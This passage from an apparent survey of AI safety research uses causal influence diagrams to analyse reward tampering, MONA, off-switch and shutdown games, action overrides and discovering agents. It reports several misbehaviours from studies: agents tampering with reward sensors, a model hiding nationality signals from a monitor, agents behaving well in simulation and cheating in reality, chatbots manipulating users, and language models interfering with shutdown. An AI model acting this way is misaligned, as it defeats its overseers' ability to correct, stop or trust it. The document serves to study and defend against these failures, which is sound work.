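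In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Kumar and colleagues measure tampering by comparing the number written to the blocks with the number the agent reads. This measure cannot distinguish deliberate tampering from clumsiness, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator left the blocks alone. A third agent learned from approval scores, which rate each action by its long-term value, and always chose the action with the highest score. It mostly gathered apples, but picked up blocks when it came close to them.

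In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose changing approval training so that the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one, asks the overseer to score the other, and learns only from that score.

Suppose an agent works half the time and pushes a block half the time. The overseer gives 1 for working and 0 for pushing, but a push adds 10 to the score the agent then reads. In ordinary approval training, pushing scores 10 and working scores 1. With decoupling, half the scores for each action arrive just after a push, so working scores 6 on average and pushing scores 5. Working therefore scores 1 more than pushing, the same difference as without tampering.

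In policy-gradient learning, each update is the score for the queried action k multiplied by ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. If tampering adds c to the score and c is independent of k, it adds E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)] to the average update. This product is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1.

The table shows results from the apple task. An episode counts as tampering if the number written and the number read ever differ by more than 10.

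| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| reward that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| the same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

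Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval alone, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The 6% rate is the same as for an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, so it probably reflects accidents. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

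These were early tests under favourable conditions. The approval scores came from a neural network trained on uncorrupted rewards, not from people, and most results average only two training runs. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts the scores for all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own scores. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is good for them.

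Uesato and colleagues' results also show a limit of causal influence diagrams. Removing a correction term from the decoupled Q-learning algorithm raised tampering from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same. A diagram that takes its utility nodes from the feedback would be identical for both versions. They therefore analyse the learning algorithm without assuming that it maximises any particular utility.

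In another of the gridworlds that Çağatan and Zhao gave to language models, an agent waters tomatoes and can make dry ones look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but an intended reward of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both. The prompts did not mention the goal or the reward, so GPT-5-mini's gap may come more from confusion about the task than from an attempt to fool the sensor.

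### Optimising one step at a time

The approval-trained agents in REALab did not take detours to reach the blocks, because they were trained on each action's own score alone. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses the same idea to prevent multi-step reward hacks. It adds approval to the immediate reward, where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

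The formal safety argument rests entirely on the path test. Under that test, the agent has no incentive to prepare a future hack, because later rewards are not utility nodes for the current action. The diagram assumes that approval does not depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits to see the outcome, the diagram needs an arrow from later states to approval, which creates a path from the action through those states to utility. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without an incentive might still find a hack by luck, or pursue one because of a character it acquired in some other way.

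One of their three experiments involves input tampering. In a small gridworld, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that the ordinary agent's final rates were 91.5% for hacking and 7.7% for doing the task as intended. With MONA and ideal approval, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also corrected the behavior of an agent that always hacked at the start of training, so it can work even when the agent has already discovered the hack.

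In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer in the artificial data, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Without using nationality, the best possible average reward was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model trained in the ordinary way exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, which the monitor did not catch. A model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

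Farquhar, Varma and colleagues then based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals came back, as the diagram would suggest, because approval now depended on an outcome the summary could influence.

In the remaining experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. After ordinary training, it wrote the same trivial test ten times and code that always returned the same value. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on tests it had not written.

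In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests can be correct, so a rater that checked only correctness would score them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner, who worked on MONA, replied that the model would not start out writing trivial tests, and that the language model rating them probably also favoured thorough ones. MONA removes a reason to prepare a hack, but a reason to do something better must come from the overseer or the model's existing habits.

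MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the model could list the expected answers in its code, and discouraging this required a penalty for long programs. Designers must therefore choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge. Filan also raised Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can be wrong about the future they imagine. For example, an overseer might approve the first paragraph of an AI's book because they expect the book to sell well, without realising that it will turn into propaganda. Compared with Hibbard's proposal, MONA depends more on the overseer's estimate of the world and less on the agent's.

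How much performance MONA loses also depends on the overseer. If the approval scores reflected perfect foresight, MONA would find an optimal policy. If they reflect how well an expert would do from each point onwards, it does at least as well as the expert. But it is unlikely to learn good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

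Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera gridworld with scores from a trained classifier. In the best run with a calibrated classifier, the agent did not hack, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low rate may be due to too little training. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to hack either.

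## A machine that people can switch off or override

People can try to switch off or override a system that turns out to have a harmful objective. Their success may depend on the system's choices as well as their own, but the diagrams so far have had only one decision-maker.

### Diagrams with two decision-makers

In a multi-agent influence diagram, each agent has its own decision nodes and utility nodes. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduces the idea with two neighbours. Alice may build a patio, which would be worth more with an ocean view. A tree in Bob's yard blocks the view, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can see whether the tree is sick but not whether Alice poisoned it. He can pay for a tree doctor, who would make the tree less likely to die that winter.

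Alice cannot work out whether poison is worthwhile without knowing what Bob would do about a sick tree. Her best policy depends on his, and in many games the dependence is mutual. Analysts therefore look for a Nash equilibrium rather than a single optimum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

Bob does not need to know Alice's policy, because he can see that the tree is sick, and in this example the cause makes no difference to its chances. Koller and Milch give a graph test for whether one decision, D1, relies on the policy behind another, D2. The analyst adds a node for D2's policy, with an arrow into D2. The analyst then checks whether the new node is d-connected to any utility node downstream of D1 that belongs to the agent making D1, given D1 and what that agent observes when making it. If no decisions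 rely on one another in a cycle, the analyst can solve them one at a time.

An agent may need to know another agent's policy to interpret its actions. Suppose one player in a card game looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other player sees only the bet. What the second player can infer about the card depends on the first player's policy. Similarly, what a machine can infer about a person's wants from their instructions depends on how the person decides which instructions to give.

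In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues define causal games, in which the arrows must be causal so that an analyst can also ask about interventions. In one example, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, knowing only whether the worker has a degree. The worker gains 5 from getting the job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

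Suppose the two types are equally common. In one equilibrium, everyone gets a degree and the firm hires only graduates. In another, nobody gets a degree and the firm hires everyone. The firm averages 0.5 in both, but workers average 3.5 with degrees and 5 without them. A prediction can hold in one equilibrium and fail in another, so analysts ask whether it holds in all of them.

Suppose the firm's policy is to hire only graduates, and the universities close. If the firm can't change its policy, it hires nobody and workers get 0. If it can, it hires everyone and workers get 5. An analyst who asks about an intervention in a game therefore has to specify which agents know about it in time to change their policies.

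Carey points out that adding a second decision-maker can rule out some incentives or make new ones possible. Assuming that the other agent is rational limits how it can behave, which may rule out an incentive that a single-agent test allows. But if the other agent observes and responds to a policy, the two policies can influence each other along routes that the original graph does not show, so a single-agent test could miss an incentive. Carey left a full theory of incentives with several agents to future work.

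### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without being sure what that utility is. The robot can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty by having Nature choose the plan's value at random. In a causal influence diagram, this value is a chance node with an information link to the person's decision but none to the robot's.

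Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows the plan's value approves it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The person's judgement therefore has a value of information of 6 to the robot, which can use that judgement only if it leaves the switch working.

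People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

The table shows how the comparison changes as the robot becomes more confident that the plan is good.

| Robot's confidence | Acting | Deferring | Deferring is best when e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
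| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 0.095 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.020 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

The best alternative to deferring is switching off in the top row and acting in the other rows. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and if the judge might make a mistake, acting is strictly better.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate the person's utility. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about that person's utility, and even then it may disable the switch.

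The robot's uncertainty also has to be well founded. Suppose the plan is good 60% of the time and the person errs 10% of the time, but the robot is 95% confident that the plan is good. It values acting at 8.5 and deferring at 8.45, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 4.6. This seems the most serious weakness of relying on uncertainty, because people most need to stop a robot when it is badly wrong about what they want.

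### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In the off-switch game, a robot that defers always does what the person decides. A real system might influence the decision or fail to carry it out, and it may have reason to, since it can rarely achieve its objective once it is switched off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a broader class of problems, which Carey's thesis calls shutdown games. The machine makes a decision, the human may request a shutdown, the machine makes another decision, and the shutdown either happens or doesn't. The human is a chance node rather than a player, so the model does not assume that the human is rational.

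Shutdown has its own node, separate from the machine's decision to obey. The machine may decide to obey but be unable to stop, for example because it has already created other agents that carry on its work. The human may also be able to shut the machine down whatever it decides.

Let H = 0 mean that the human requests a shutdown and S = 0 that the machine, along with any agents it has created, shuts down. The human's utility is U, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt define three conditions:

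- The machine is obedient if it is certain to shut down when the human asks, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- The human is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect more utility from a shutdown than from letting the machine continue.
- The machine is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, so E[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0.

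If all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof splits what the human might observe into two cases. If a shutdown would be better, a vigilant human asks for one and an obedient machine complies, so the human gets the utility of a shutdown. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The overall expected utility is therefore at least that of always shutting down, which caution guarantees is not negative.

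Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose continuing the conversation is worth 1 to the half of its users who enjoy it and −3 to the half who would rather stop, while ending it is normally worth 0. When all three conditions hold, the average value to users is 0.5, but dropping any one of them can make the average negative.

| What the chatbot does | Condition that fails | Average utility |
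|---|---|---|
| lets users decide freely and stops when they ask | none | 0.5 |
| opens a new window when they ask it to stop | obedience | −1 |
| makes users feel too guilty to ask | vigilance | −1 |
| takes over their medical reminders, so that losing it would cost them 5 | caution | −1 |

In the last row, the chatbot has made itself indispensable. Users who dislike it are right not to ask for a shutdown, because they would then lose 5 instead of 3.

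Obedience depends on how a machine responds when someone sets a request from outside, not just on how it responds to the requests that happen to occur. Otherwise, a machine that prevented every request would count as perfectly obedient. An outsider can test obedience by issuing a request and observing the response, without knowing the machine's objective. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Other models complied, and the results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

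A machine can also do what people want without obeying them. A chatbot could manipulate all its users into saying the opposite of what they want, and then do the opposite of what they say. It would stop for exactly the right users and average 0.5, the same as the well-behaved chatbot. Carey and Everitt call such a machine shutdown aligned. Its success depends on having the right model of its users. If their values changed and they cared only about being obeyed, the chatbot would still disobey them, and they would be better off if it shut down.

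Alexander Turner proposed that people are in control of a machine if it would still serve them after their values changed. Carey and Everitt make this precise by requiring the machine to do at least as well as shutting down would, after any change in the human's values and behaviour that does not make the human less vigilant. They prove that a machine meets this standard if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The machine does not have to be cautious, so an indispensable machine can meet the standard.

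The guarantee of non-negative utility still allows some manipulation. A machine might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they end up better off overall than if it had been shut down. The guarantee's conditions are also hard to meet. Ensuring vigilance with certainty may require constant supervision, and it isn't always clear what counts as a shutdown for a system that runs an electricity network.

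### Designs for accepting shutdown

Carey and Everitt use the three conditions to compare earlier designs. One of these, utility indifference, gives the machine a compensating reward when a shutdown request arrives, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. However, the machine then plans as if no request will come, and it may create other agents that nobody can switch off.

Under causal indifference, the machine plans for both possibilities but ignores its own influence on which one occurs. This is a path-specific objective, like the ones for content recommenders, and it blocks the path from the machine's first decision to the request. The machine has reason to stay able to shut down, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. In one example where manipulation helps with the machine's task, both kinds of indifferent machine manipulate the human. They obey every request they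 receive, but the human sometimes fails to make one, and the average utility is −1/4.

A machine that uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's preferences can fail if its model of them is wrong. In one example, an operator wants one of three actions. The machine believes that manipulating the operator shifts their answer by one place, and that it can undo this by shifting the answer back. It therefore expects more utility from manipulation than the 2/3 available from asking honestly and obeying. If the operator actually answers accurately whether or not they are manipulated, shifting the answer back produces the wrong action, and the average utility is −2/3.

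Carey and Everitt propose treating obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints, and letting the machine maximise any reward within them. If some policy satisfies all three, this method finds one. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility, and designers who knew this utility could have the machine maximise it directly. Without that knowledge, they would need approximations, such as penalties for large or irreversible effects to encourage caution, and tools for detecting lies to support vigilance.

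### Overriding single actions

A supervisor can also let a machine keep running and replace some of its actions, as when a driving instructor grabs the wheel. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what reinforcement learning (RL) agents learn from this. The usual model of reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process, in which the state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The paper's modified-action version adds a rule that determines which action takes place, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The rule can represent a supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor.

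An agent could avoid overrides by changing its surroundings, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. It could also change its policy so that the supervisor objects less. In both cases the policy depends on the override rule, so the learning algorithm has a response incentive on that rule.

Algorithms that are equivalent without overrides can respond differently to them. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. After each action, it updates that action's estimate using the reward and the highest estimate in the next state. The override rule does not appear in this calculation, so Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

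Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates its estimates using the next action instead of the best one. When actions can be overridden, the next action could mean the one the policy selects or the one that is carried out. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy selects and, like Q-learning, ends up ignoring overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is carried out, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the present action. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and favour those with higher total reward, can adapt to overrides in any way that increases that reward.

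Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small environment where the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and gets the other task 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in each. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

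| Algorithm | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action attempted in reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| evolution strategies | real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An agent that chose the real task and completed it honestly in both settings would have an expected reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well in simulation and cheating in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low rewards, because their agents keep getting caught, which reveals the flaw to the supervisor.

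As in the decoupled-approval tests, a diagram of the environment and its rewards does not distinguish between the algorithms, so Langlois and Everitt draw a separate diagram of what each algorithm optimises. The Q-learning diagram omits the override rule's effect on actions, so it shows no incentive to evade the supervisor.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In one gridworld, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables the off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch and avoid the whisky. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated in the off-switch test, probably because training was unstable.

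Designers can get the better behaviour in both cases by choosing what to record as the agent's action. For the whisky, they can record the action the agent selected. Drunkenness then becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid it, whereas it would ignore the whisky's effects if they recorded the action that takes place. For a supervisor's interventions, they can keep recording the action that takes place, so that the agent still ignores the off switch. Recording the selected action works for the whisky because its effect depends only on the state and that action, but it doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

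*Discovering Agents* (2022) also separates what the agent selects from what takes place, using a decision node for the first and a chance node for the second. The agent controls only its selection, even if the action that follows is a movement of its own body.

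## A mouse, a thermostat and an actor-critic system: finding the agent by experiment

In the earlier cases, whoever drew the diagram had already decided which variables the agent chose and what it was trying to achieve. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose a way to find out both by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

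The definition is meant to separate acting for a reason from getting a good result by accident. A firm sets its price to make a profit, so it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a valve would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### A mouse on ice

A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0.

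A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of getting the cheese is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens when an experimenter moves the cheese or changes the ice.

| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Value of choosing right | Value of choosing left |
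|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Moving the cheese reverses the best choice, as does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. Making both changes leaves the best choice the same. A mouse that learns of these changes and switches direction when the best choice reverses is an agent. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does just as well in the first row, but it is not an agent because it would go right in every row.

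### Mechanism nodes

The causal influence diagram for the mouse has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to the utility node. The diagram doesn't represent the ice or the location of the cheese, so it cannot show how the mouse would react if either changed.

Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable a mechanism node, which represents how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the 0.75 chance of going the chosen way. The mechanism for the utility is the 0.9 chance that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. In a mechanised causal graph, each mechanism has an arrow into its own variable, and an arrow between two mechanisms means that changing the first changes the second. In the mouse example, arrows run from the position and utility mechanisms to the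 policy.

These arrows seem to run backwards, from the consequences of a choice to the choice, but they make sense if the mouse faces the same problem many times. Changing a mechanism means changing it in every trial, so the mouse can learn about the change and adapt. Changing an ordinary variable means interfering in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, for example by pushing the mouse to the left once, so it cannot adapt its policy to the change.

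Repetition also lets us derive the graph. Suppose a gambler plays two rounds on a row of slot machines. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on which machine they played in the first and what it paid. If we remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph, a direct arrow remains from the payout mechanism, the rule that sets the payouts, to the second-round policy. Merging the two rounds then produces a one-round graph in which the payout mechanism influences the policy.

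The mouse wants cheese for its own sake but cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues call some of the arrows between mechanisms terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W no longer affects any other variable.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when V no longer affects any other variable.

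The experimenter cuts off a variable's effects by making the variables it directly affects ignore their direct causes in every trial. The arrow from the utility's mechanism to the mouse's policy meets the first condition because the utility has no effects to cut off. It meets the second because a mouse whose choice did not affect its position would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved. The arrow from the position's mechanism fails the first condition because a mouse that got cheese at random, wherever it stood, would have no reason to adapt to the ice.

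### The discovery procedure

The procedure turns experiments on a system into a causal influence diagram in five steps:

1. List the variables and give each one a mechanism. The mouse problem has three variables and three mechanisms.
2. Take each ordered pair of these six nodes. Hold the other four fixed, vary the first of the pair, and draw an arrow if the probabilities of the second change.
3. Check each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions above, and mark it as terminal if it meets both.
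4. Wherever a terminal arrow runs from one mechanism to another, label the first mechanism's variable a utility node and the second's a decision node. Label all remaining variables chance nodes.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows link their mechanisms, directly or through other mechanisms.

Deleting the mechanisms leaves the original diagram of the mouse, with its choice as the decision, its position as a chance node and the cheese as the utility. Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for the reverse direction. It starts from a diagram and works out which mechanisms each policy depends on, using a version of Koller and Milch's test for whether one decision relies on another.

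In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But the experimenter may have to repeat each comparison for many settings of the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of variables. The procedure looks feasible for a small simulated system but impractical for most others unless the experimenter can make simplifying assumptions.

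In the LessWrong discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov raised a deeper difficulty, which is that people often cannot intervene on a mechanism, such as the rule by which a person forms preferences. He argued that if a modeller can observe a mechanism only through the variable it controls, the mechanism could be anything the modeller imagines. Tom Everitt, a co-author, replied that the paper's main value is conceptual. The experiment must be possible in principle to give claims about agents a definite meaning, but nobody has to run it. The paper itself requires a clear procedure for measuring and changing each mechanism, so claims about agents lack that definite meaning where no such procedure exists.

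### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Directed paths from its decisions to its utilities join them into a single group, separate from every other agent's group.
- Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, all agents respond with policies that are optimal given the policies of the others.
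- An agent with several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The central step of the proof starts with a decision and a path from it to one of the agent's utilities. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it and makes everything else ignore the decision. The agent then chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If the experimenter changes the last rule so that the utility is 1 only when the copied value is 0, the agent switches to 0. This switch reveals an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy. Cutting off the decision's effects makes all policies equally good, so the agent has no reason to switch, and the arrow is terminal.

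The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption. It shows that experiments can locate ideal agents in a system made up of ideal agents and ordinary mechanisms, but not that a real animal or neural network is close enough to the ideal for the procedure to work. A mouse that took months to notice that the cheese had moved would look like an ordinary mechanism in a week-long experiment. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also mislabel other variables as decisions. The abstract of the 2023 journal version, available as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, limits the claim to detecting agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

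### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room is too cold. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

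"Discovering Agents" applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Suppose a program learns to go right on the ice and its developers then stop training it. When the cheese moves, the program still goes right, and its average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.30. Training it again would produce a program that goes left. The training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

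The incentives in the earlier sections therefore mostly belong to training. The claim that a recommender has an incentive to polarise its users is a claim about which policies training would select. The finished recommender might not adapt if users began to react differently, but until then it would go on polarising them. An auditor who tested only the finished system and saw no adaptation could correctly conclude that it was not an agent, but this would not be evidence that it was safe.

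In the discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that reflexes would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so a reflex gets its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. Everitt suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt without anyone or anything having to remake them. Humans are proper agents in this sense, but an ant probably isn't quite one.

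Some such distinction seems necessary, because an object can easily inherit agency from its makers. Furniture makers would build chairs differently if human knees bent the other way, so a chair together with its makers passes the test as easily as a thermostat does.

### Models that adapt within a conversation

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but it differs from other frozen policies because its replies depend on everything in the conversation so far. If it has read that the cheese has moved, or has seen several attempts fail, it may go left without any retraining.

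Whether a model with fixed weights changes its policy depends on what counts as one trial. If a trial is a whole conversation, the policy is the rule that turns any transcript into a next reply, and this rule never changes. If a trial is a single attempt within the conversation, the policy for the next attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, as the gambler's did, so the model can be an agent. The second definition of a trial seems better for predicting what a model will do over a long task, and the first for predicting how training will change it.

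In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They use a hierarchy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which creatures adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. They place language models at the top level, learning from others, because people can teach them things in a prompt. Leventov made the related objection that mechanised graphs hold policies fixed within a trial, while people who reflect on their own policies can change one after a single event. Others who know this will take it into account.

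Experiments have given mixed results on how well models adapt to rewards in a conversation. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a numerical score after each answer and included all earlier answers and scores in the next prompt. As these accumulated, the models' answers improved on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. Performance dropped without the scores.

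Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, also reversed the scores, so that the best attempts had the lowest ones. This resembles moving the cheese, because a system that maximises the score should change direction. But Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, improved almost as much with reversed scores as with true ones, and random or missing scores made little difference either.

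They then tested six small and mid-range models on programming problems, showing each model the same earlier attempts with different scores attached. In 213 of the 360 model-problem pairs, the model did no better with the earlier attempts than without them. In another 133, the model improved but did at least as well with random or reversed scores as with true ones. True scores gave the best results in only 14. The models seem to have been imitating the attempts they saw. Showing Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts without scores raised the share of its answers that repeated one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%.

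These results are good evidence that the models were not maximising the score in the prompt. They are weaker evidence that the models cannot adapt, because the prompt still described the programming problem, and a model trying to write a correct program should ignore a score that favours broken ones. A cleaner test would change which action is right and check whether the model's action changes to match. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a similar test, which measures whether a model's final action changes when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when only irrelevant cues change.

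A model that adapts in a conversation may be pursuing a goal that its user just typed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves "agency" for behaviour driven by the system's own objective. It concludes that no existing experiment on deceptive models has established such agency, since an objective supplied by training or the prompt could explain the same behaviour. The causal definition is less demanding because it allows the goal to come from training or a prompt, provided that the system would change its policy to keep pursuing it.

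### Agency as the shorter description

Dennett's intentional stance is an older approach to the same question. Taking this stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Roughly, an agent is anything whose behaviour can be predicted well this way. Kenton and colleagues say their own definition can be read as either an alternative to this idea or an elaboration of it.

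Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer compares two ways of describing a system's behaviour. A device description lists how the system reacts to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it well, with occasional mistakes. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

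P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>agent</sub> / (M<sub>agent</sub> + M<sub>device</sub>),

where each M is the average probability that descriptions of that kind assign to the observed behaviour. A description that makes behaviour more probable also allows the observer to record it in fewer bits, so this amounts to asking which kind of description compresses the behaviour better.

They tested this in a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend on its last move and on the kind of square in front of it, which gives 24 situations. With four possible moves in each situation, there are about 280 trillion deterministic devices. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. The odds in the table follow from their results.

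| Behaviour | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

Whether the object counts as an agent can depend on the observer. In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would call it an agent, while one who did not would call it a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their definition of agency as relative.

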